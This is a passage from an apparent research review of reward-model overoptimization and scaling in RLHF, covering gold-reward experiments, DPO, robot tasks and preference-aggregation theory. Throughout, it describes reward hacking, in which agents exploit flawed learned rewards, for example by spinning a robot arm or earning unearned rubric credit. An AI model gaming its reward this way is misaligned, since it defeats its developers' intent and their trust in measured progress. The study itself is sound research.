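In the OpenAI experiments, the larger of the two policies did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. It started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training against a predictor of 12 million parameters, but both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The results were similar with a predictor of 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

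*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with larger policies. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model called the verifier checks a response against a list of criteria and awards credit for each one it meets. The experiment trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with a weak verifier and compared the verifier's decisions with those of a reference panel. The larger policies earned more credit from the panel. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier newly credited during training, and that share grew at about the same rate for all three policies.

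### Why more data helps so slowly

Gao and colleagues left open how gold reward depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula for this relationship in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and predictors of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so a larger M meant more prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

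This peak grew linearly with the square root of log M. The fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.992 for the smallest predictor, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. For the smallest predictor, linear growth in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and the difference was not statistically significant. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse (0.803 and 0.571). When the researchers drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell slightly, to between 0.947 and 0.963.

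√(log M) grows extremely slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, another 4,000-fold increase.

It would be natural to blame such a curve on predictors that are running out of capacity. Aouad and colleagues show that the same curve arises when capacity is unlimited. In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each new prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The agent sees M comparisons and then picks a suitable response, staying within a KL divergence K of a starting policy that has no information about rewards. Its average gain is at most

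σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of the bound that depends on data comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward. The agent can do no better than pick the top response among the 2pM or so that it has information about. The maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws, from an average of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws to about 3.9 for 10,000.

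This limit applies however the agent uses the comparisons and whatever the predictor's size, because even a perfect statistician with unlimited computing power cannot extract information that the comparisons do not contain. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow an average gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 3 million allow at most 4.7. Small gains from additional data are therefore not by themselves evidence that a predictor has reached the limit of its capacity.

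Aouad and colleagues construct a case in the model where the agent's gain comes within a constant factor of the bound. The agent sees comparisons between every pair in a chosen set of responses, and the predictor scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing harder against such a predictor never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory therefore explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it. The fall requires a predictor that overrates some responses because it has too little data or capacity.

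The theoretical model treats rewards as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A real language model generalizes from the responses it has seen to similar ones, and the fraction p only crudely accounts for this. The gold rewards also weren't exactly normal. On all four prompts that the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side. The formula's close fit despite these differences is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the explanation behind the formula.

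### How far to optimize for a given amount of data

Based on the bound, Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget K, the amount of divergence that developers allow during training, grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization for no possible gain.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or nearly log N − 1 when N is large. The rule makes N proportional to the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies drawing ten times as many responses. With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the KL budget is log 3,000, or about 8, which allows roughly 8,200 responses per prompt. In practice nobody knows p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget when the data grow than for setting the initial one.

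The rule is unsafe for a misspecified predictor because it has no term for capacity. With unlimited ratings, it would allow unlimited optimization, but optimizing the additive predictor past a certain strength would still harm patients. A developer who raised the budget each time new data arrived would eventually pass that point.

### Direct preference optimization and simple features

In direct preference optimization, the policy itself defines the implicit reward, so a small policy is also a small reward predictor. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this method and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, using seven strengths of the KL penalty. They measured quality as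 the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to summaries written by people.

All three methods overoptimized as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold reward.

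Model size had a large effect. Under the same penalties, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point, reached lower quality and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO.

Using responses to new prompts, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit rewards response length could explain. Length explained much more in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and it also explained more when the penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. They propose that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which can mislead it on responses unlike the training data.

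The additive predictor fails in this way because it applies a rule that holds for nearly all patients to the few for whom it is wrong. A small language model may similarly learn that longer summaries tend to be better without learning when they are not. This is a hypothesis. In the experiment, length and reward were more closely linked in the small model, but that does not show that the model was unable to learn a better rule.

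Length is only part of the problem. When the researchers added a correction for length to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it still overoptimized. They also describe a cause unrelated to capacity. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first response over the second and the other favouring the second over the first. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two equal probability, whether that is 50% each or almost nothing. The policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on the third response, which nobody has judged. Comparisons that included the third response would prevent this, but adding parameters would not.

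People supplied the training labels but GPT-4 judged the outcome, so this is not a strict gold-reward experiment, and some of the measured decline could reflect disagreement between people and GPT-4. Changing the model's size also changes the policy and the predictor together, so the larger models' better results could come from either one.

### Has a small predictor ever reached its floor?

The gold-reward design can show unusually clearly when a predictor lacks capacity. Noisy human labels keep the loss above zero even for a perfect predictor. When the gold model always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, a predictor that can reproduce its ranking can bring the loss as close to zero as the data allow. If a small predictor's loss stopped falling well above zero despite a continuing supply of new comparisons, label noise could not be the reason. Limited capacity would be the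 most likely explanation, though poor training could also be responsible.

No study here trains a small predictor on enough data to show whether it stops improving. The OpenAI experiments included the smallest predictors, starting at 3 million parameters, but stopped at 90,000 comparisons, when predictors of every size were still benefiting from more data. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons, but their smallest predictor had 600 million parameters.

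Their fits give weak evidence against a floor in that range. A predictor that was running out of capacity should level off sooner than the formula predicts, and the smallest should do so first. Instead, the formula fitted the smallest predictor best. However, a slight bend could easily go unnoticed with only ten points on a slowly rising curve. Aouad and colleagues also fit and plot each size separately and do not compare the heights of the curves numerically, so their analysis does not settle whether more data narrows the gap between small and large predictors.

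In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained predictors of 70 million and 160 million parameters to imitate a gold model of 7 billion. After each round of policy training, they collected new comparisons from the latest policy and trained a new predictor. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount remained after the fourth, which might look like a sign of a floor.

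The OpenAI formula predicts diminishing gains even with no floor. If α and β stay constant and training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the gold reward is higher by β × d × log k than after a single round. Moving from one round to two adds 0.69 × β × d, while moving from three to four adds 0.29 × β × d.

The amount of data is another possible explanation. Each round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with one comparison each, so the final predictor was trained on at most 4,000 comparisons. That is only twice the number at which predictors in the OpenAI experiments began to do better than guessing.

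## Does a larger predictor always give a better agent?

In the gold-reward experiments, larger predictors usually led to better agents, but experiments with simulated robots show that they don't always do so. Some errors remain even when a predictor can give every outcome its own score and has unlimited data.

### Accurate predictors and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested learned rewards on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so the researchers could label comparisons without error and measure the trained agents' actual performance.

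They recorded an expert policy while replacing some share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They then compared every pair of recordings, which gave data sets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, and trained a neural network with two small hidden layers on each set. The table shows the network's accuracy on new comparisons after training on the largest data set, and how often the resulting agents completed the task.

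| Task | Test accuracy | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failed agents scored higher on the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so poor training of the agents does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the failed agent scored 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the agent trained on the true reward. The failed agent folded up its arm and spun it. Fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the spinning arm reached speeds that the data did not cover.

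In Feeding, almost every recording showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The predictor learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. Both distances fall as the spoon approaches the mouth, but the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes it, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

Tien and colleagues take the high test accuracy as a sign that the network had enough capacity and data. The example of the two medicines shows why accuracy cannot establish this. The additive predictor leads the agent to the worst choice, even though it picks the better outcome in 96% of random pairs of patients from the first data set, ignoring ties. Its accuracy is this high because only about 4% of those pairs include a patient who took both medicines.

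The argument that capacity was not the problem is stronger for Feeding. Two units of a neural network are enough to compute an absolute value, so the network could have represented the correct distance, but its training data lacked examples of the spoon behind the head.

### Larger networks on the robot tasks

Tien and colleagues varied the size of the network and found that performance improved steadily with size only in Feeding with the largest data set. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also fell, as one would expect if the larger networks had more estimation error.

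A further test may help explain why a larger predictor can give a worse agent even when it fits better. The researchers compared a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to one with three hidden layers of 256 units each. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward with EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and other changes that don't affect the best policy. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent.

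| States used for the comparison | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| States in the predictor's training data | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| States the agent visited during its own training | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger network predicted the true reward more accurately than the smaller one on states covered by the training data, but less accurately on the states the agent visited. Both networks did much worse on the agent's states. Extra parameters let a network fit the training data more closely, but they add no information about situations missing from the data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its error bound. More comparisons can improve the fit on the training distribution, while comparisons closer to the policy's own outputs can reduce the mismatch between that distribution and those outputs.

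This result covers only two networks, so it does not show how often the reversal happens. Both networks were tiny, with roughly 10,000 and 140,000 parameters, and learned only from the comparisons, unlike the pretrained predictors in the text experiments.

### One useful feature

In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger network produced an agent that could scratch. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help either, although the labels were perfect. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network received everything the true reward depended on, including the tool's current and previous positions and forces, so a large enough network could have computed whether a scratch had happened.

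Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the target. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network had previously learned simpler cues, each involving only a few variables, that held throughout a recording. The new input resembles the product term that corrects the additive predictor. However, the additive predictor could not compute its missing term, while the network probably could have computed the scratching input but did not learn to. The extra input also made the task much easier, since the true reward depends directly on scratching.

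In a version of Feeding where the learned reward worked well, the researchers hid the inputs that described the food. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without those inputs, so only the reward predictor needed them. A larger network would not have helped, because it would still have had no information about the food.

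### Learned rewards that fail with a new agent

An agent can perform well even when its learned reward is poor. If people keep comparing the agent's latest behaviour, the predictor only has to help that agent improve from where it is now. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze such rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons in every run. They varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million total steps, during which the software collected the comparisons. Longer training made the original agents better and the new agents worse. They suggest that the better-trained agents produced mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons contained little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. They did not see the same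 effect in a small gridworld.

In a different gridworld, agents earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. With a single network as the predictor, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. The original agents had rarely visited the other room, and the network gave some cells there high scores by accident. When the researchers averaged the scores of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

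McKinney and colleagues did not vary network size, but too little capacity is an unlikely cause in either case. In the gridworld, the network received each cell as a separate input, so it could give each cell any score. In HalfCheetah, the true reward is essentially linear in the network's inputs.

### Richer representations and preference cycles

A reward predictor for language computes its score from an internal representation of the prompt and response, written φ below. A richer representation lets the predictor distinguish more responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a richer representation can also expose disagreements that no set of scores can reproduce.

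In their model, people have different utilities, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. The representation may not be able to tell these two responses from certain others, so let p_φ be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same to it. Finally, let q be the probability that the predictor gives. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that knows every p, is then exactly

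average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ q).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information the representation discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the scores are from reproducing the preferences still visible in the representation.

The split is exact because log(p/q) equals log(p/p_φ) + log(p_φ/q). The predictor must give the same q to all pairs that look the same to it, so log(p_φ/q) is constant across them, and averaging over those pairs replaces its weight p with p_φ.

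Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with three responses that form a cycle. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. Two binary features describe the responses, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

A representation that uses only the first feature does not distinguish the first response from the third. Against the second response, one of them wins two-thirds of the time and the other wins one-third, which averages to one half. Every preference is therefore even under this representation, and the predictor can reproduce them all by giving the three responses the same score. The agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is the KL divergence between a two-thirds chance and an even chance, or 0.057 for each pair of different responses.

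A representation with both features distinguishes all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. To match the preferences, each response would have to score ln 2 higher than the one it beats. These differences would add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, around the cycle, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The predictor does best by scoring all three responses equally, which again gives an agreement cost of 0.057.

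The richer representation has moved the loss from one term to the other without changing the total. More generally, if a richer representation keeps every distinction that a simpler one makes, its output layer can copy the simpler predictor's scores, so its best possible total loss on the same comparisons cannot be higher. The agreement cost can rise, but with a perfect fit the embedding loss falls by at least as much.

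Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two terms. The bound on the embedding loss cannot rise as the representation becomes richer. The bound on the agreement cost depends on how often three responses form a cycle and how strong the cycle is, and a lower bound on this frequency cannot fall as the representation becomes richer. They conclude that the best size of representation depends on the data. But lower bounds that move in opposite directions do not prove that the total loss ever rises.

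Their experiments used a synthetic population with cyclic disagreements, joke ratings from the Jester data set, and people's rankings of types of sushi. As the dimension of the representation increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. They found similar patterns in MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot dialogues.

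In the synthetic tests, each larger representation kept all the distinctions of the smaller ones, so the best possible loss could not have risen. Any rise in these tests must come from how the researchers obtained the scores. They fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit. In the tests of direct preference optimization, they evaluated a fixed policy instead of fitting one for each dimension. Developers also fit predictors imperfectly, so such a rise could matter in practice, but a richer representation would not make it unavoidable.

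Training the representation and the scores together does not guarantee a good balance. Dong and colleagues simulated ten rounds of refitting the scores and then shifting the responses towards those with high scores, and the total excess loss increased over the rounds. They also prove that the process can settle only where all the responses still in use have the same score, so the agent can't use the reward to choose between them.

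Excess loss measures how well the scores reproduce pooled preferences, not the agent's regret. Suppose we add a fourth response that people prefer to each of the others nine times out of ten. A predictor that distinguishes all four ranks it first, so the agent chooses it, even though the cycle among the other three still causes an agreement cost. A predictor that cannot tell the responses apart has no agreement cost, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the best one. A lower total loss doesn't guarantee a better agent either. Among additive predictors for the two medicines, the one with the best fit led to the worst treatment.

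### Users with different preferences

Even a perfect fit to pooled preferences can lead to low average utility, because votes carry little information about how much voters care. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with differences in utility multiplied by β = 5. For 30% of users, response X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. For the other 70%, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 0.2.

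The average utility is 0.30 for X and 0.14 for Y. Users in the first group choose X 99.3% of the time, and users in the second group choose it 26.9% of the time, so X wins only 48.6% of all comparisons. With unlimited data, the predictor gives Y the higher score, so an agent that maximizes the score chooses Y and earns less than half the average utility of X.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this ratio the distortion: the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves. In the example it is 2.1. They prove that if each user answers only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

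(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for some population, which is 2.5 when β = 5. Their analysis gives every response its own score and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit, so neither capacity nor data can remove this loss.

RLHF with a limit on KL divergence does much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and has no upper limit if the choice of one response in a comparison depends on the other. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Its worst-case distortion stays close to β/2.

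In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores, and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting policy produces. In a representative case, the distortion grows like β × B, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the comparisons and in the starting policy's output. If a response is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in that output, B is at least 6.9.

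When the two distributions match, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible rate. Developers can therefore avoid the exponential loss by choosing the comparisons accordingly. The smaller loss in the example with X and Y would remain, because Y wins more often than X no matter how often people compare them.

### Evaluators who miss important differences

People can also agree about what they want and still give misleading comparisons because some differences are hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by assuming that

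log-odds of choosing A over B = default tendency + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B).

The true reward here is the value a person would assign after considering all the relevant information. The default tendency covers influences such as a response's position or format. A nearly even vote can mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that one is much better but the evaluators missed the reason. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

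Xing's main example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no default tendencies. Attention differs between pairs. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average share of wins. That share is 60% for A and 64% for B, so the fit puts B first, and the agent loses 1 unit of true reward by choosing it.

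The predictor in this example has a separate score for each response, so the error is not caused by too few parameters. A method that kept the majority vote for each pair could still choose A, because without default tendencies each majority shows which response is better, but it could not recover the size of the differences. Xing proves that if default tendencies are also unknown, any set of true rewards can account for the observed votes. For example, C might be the best response, and people might favour A and B for their format. In that case, neither a larger neural network nor more comparisons of the same kind can identify the true rewards.

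When attention is low but known, and there are no default tendencies, more data can help, but it may take a lot. The number of comparisons needed to determine which of two responses is better grows with the inverse square of attention. If attention times the reward difference is 0.1, a 5% error rate takes at least 324 comparisons. Cutting attention to a tenth raises this minimum to 32,400, and if attention is zero, no number of comparisons is enough.

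Xing looked for preference cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of language models. After Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008).

These votes combine many prompts and people, which can create cycles even when no one's attention lapses, so the result does not show that attention was the cause. The effect was also small. After allowing for noise, the best set of scores lost about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, though a small loss of fit does not rule out a large regret.

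### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something for what it will lead to. A person who orders vegetables may enjoy them, or may dislike the taste but want to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that a reward predictor can fail to distinguish these motives even when it is trained on unlimited comparisons and has a separate score for every state of the world.

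Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, an intermediate state has −1, and the goal has a large reward, which we can set at 100. An agent that tries to leave the common state has only a 1% chance per step of reaching the intermediate state. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on and averages 0.97 per step, while the worst stays in the intermediate state and earns −1 per step.

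Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and prefer the one that leads to better long-term prospects. The intermediate state then looks very attractive, because the goal is one step away. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clips they see, so it attributes their choices to the state itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state, plus a constant:

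| State | True reward | Learned reward, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

An agent can stay in the intermediate state and collect a learned reward of 97.1 at every step. If it goes on to the goal, it faces a long wait in the common state and averages only 1.9. So it stays, and gets the worst possible true reward. A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the other two scores were exactly right, a score of 1 for the intermediate state would be enough to keep the agent there.

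The predictor could have represented the true rewards, and it fitted the comparisons perfectly. The error comes from the assumption about how people choose. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of true reward and long-term value, but even a small share of long-term value can be enough to make it unsafe.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments where the agent can rarely return to the most rewarding states but can easily stay in states that lead towards them. They cite a 2018 experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key. Finishing the level ended the game, so the agent stayed where the learned reward was high, at the top of a ladder on the way to the key. In many other environments, a reward for useful intermediate steps speeds up learning, and designers often add one.

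### How wrong can a model of human behaviour be?

Nobody has a perfect model of how people turn goals into choices, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, for agents that learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons. They measured the human model's error as the KL divergence between people's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

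Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging worst-case result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, and any limit on the KL divergence, there is a possible human whose behaviour stays within that limit but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this human by changing the probabilities of only the actions in the data, leaving almost identical actions alone. They consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

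They also prove a more reassuring bound under an extra condition:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. This rules out the abrupt changes in the worst-case proof. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter increases cannot become more likely again if the parameter increases further. When the condition holds, a better model of human behaviour lowers the upper limit on the error. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where the condition does not hold.

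Their simulations covered people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions, undervalue the future, or are still learning the task. In each case, small mistakes in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers changed the assumed model from a nearly perfect player to one that imitated these people.

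This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that a correct human model would identify a unique reward. Xing's result shows that comparisons can fail to identify one when attention and default tendencies are unknown. The bound is also consistent with the example of means and ends, in which the assumed model of human choice was far from the truth.

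Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward but not the agent's regret. They explain that performance cannot be bounded without knowing the agent's environment, because in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss.

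## Are present reward models too small for what people want?

Whether real reward models are too small depends on how complicated people's preferences are and how well a pretrained language model already represents them. Experiments with synthetic rewards and simulated robots cannot answer this question.

### How complicated is the intended function?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, has long argued that no short description captures human values, so a specification must include many separate values and the trade-offs between them. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he adds that leaving out a single value could ruin the outcome. For example, an agent that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. Such an agent has the same defect as one trained on a predictor with a missing feature.

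Others expect pretraining to supply most of this complexity. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a reward model could learn about human intentions from existing prose and video before anyone gave it feedback. Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 LessWrong essay that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. If so, the model would have little to learn from the comparisons even if human values were very complex, because the comparisons would only need to pick out concepts it already has.

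Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a highly capable AI to misunderstand human values, and that the hard part is making it pursue them. The distinction also applies to reward models, since a network can represent the right concepts and still output a score that reflects them poorly.

If values do not compress, accuracy should keep rising with predictor size over a wide range, mostly in unusual cases where several considerations interact. If pretraining supplies the concepts, a predictor should learn from few comparisons, and its accuracy should depend more on what the base model knows than on its number of parameters. But larger base models usually know more, so both views predict some benefit from size. Testing which judgements improve, and whether a small model with better data can match a larger one, is more informative.

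### Early measurements and small predictors

In the 2020 summarization experiments, OpenAI's researchers trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from the smallest model to the largest would raise accuracy by about 11 points, and getting the same gain from data would take about 1,300 times as many comparisons.

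Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic extended the range in 2022 by training predictors with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both predictor size and the amount of data. They also trained separate predictors on two halves of their comparisons, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two predictors' scores stayed closer together when the predictors were larger.

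In 2022, OpenAI used a reward predictor with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT, whose largest version had 175 billion. The smaller predictor saved computing power, and training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. A predictor much smaller than the model it trained was therefore large enough to bring a big improvement, although a larger one might have brought more.

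Some later projects made the reward model larger than the policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used reward models of 72 billion parameters to train a policy of 32 billion. In the gold-reward experiments of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a fit to 16 configurations shows similar gains from enlarging either model. When the reward model reasons before answering, each doubling of its size is associated with 116 more Elo points, and each doubling of the policy's size with 119. When the reward model answers directly, the figures are 136 and 176.

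### Which judgements improve with size?

Wang and colleagues wanted far more preference data than paid raters could supply, so they used votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They built about 15 million pairs of answers, marked the answer with more net votes in each pair as preferred, and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the loss on 12 other sets of comparisons as the amount of training data grew.

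On three adversarial tests, in which the worse response is well written but contains an error or misses the point, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On six objective tests, the models had to identify which of two responses was correct, for example in mathematics or programming. The smallest model did not improve on any of these six. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all six.

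Three subjective tests used judgements by the public, trained annotators and GPT-4. More training data did not lower the loss on these tests at any model size. The smallest model did clearly worse than the other two, which were about equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of these judges favour long or heavily formatted answers, a preference that the reward models gradually lost. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on the public's and the annotators' judgements, but more data still did not improve the results.

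They also fine-tuned ordinary language models, without the StackExchange stage, on an open collection of about 800,000 comparisons. The data were the same for both sizes. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly, after the same correction for style.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by users of Chatbot Arena | 66.2 | 68.1 |
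| Helpfulness, labelled mainly by GPT-4 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Harmlessness, labelled mainly by GPT-4 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| Polished but wrong or off-topic responses | 83.4 | 87.9 |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics, RM-Bench | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics, PPE | 79.0 | 79.4 |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold added 11 points on exam questions but only 2 on users' votes. The gain on exam questions fits the view that pretrained knowledge determines much of a predictor's accuracy, since a larger base model stores more facts. The small gain on votes could mean that seven billion parameters are nearly enough to predict them, or that disagreement among voters hides an improvement. Which explanation is right matters because, as Wang and colleagues note, reward models are hardest to replace for subjective judgements like these.

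One of their training curves resembles the two-medicine example. In most StackExchange pairs, people preferred the longer answer. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of those pairs correctly, but only 57% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. With more data, its accuracy on the second group rose roughly logarithmically, and its accuracy on the first did not fall. Unlike the additive predictor, the network could evidently represent both the common cases and the exceptions, and needed more data to learn them.

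### Small models trained on better data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how far better data can make up for a smaller model. They started from 40 million public preference pairs. People checked a small part under strict rules. Language models and reward models then used those verified examples to check the rest. The team trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that passed.

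Their model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. It scored lower than INF-ORM on two of them, by 4.8 points on RewardBench and 8.2 on its harder successor, RewardBench 2. Even the 0.6-billion model was slightly more accurate than INF-ORM on human votes (65.3% against 64.2%), so INF-ORM's size was not what limited its accuracy there. Training data that resemble a benchmark can also raise scores on it, so the comparison is weaker evidence about preferences in general.

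Size still helped when the data were the same. In the series built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the average rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. Each doubling added about 2.9 points at the start of this range and 1.5 at the end. The choice of base model also mattered. The version built on Meta's Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8. That is 6.5 points above the Qwen3 version of the same size, a larger difference than the 4.1 points gained by going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

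The averages don't show where the additional parameters helped. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and varies the length and formatting of both. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

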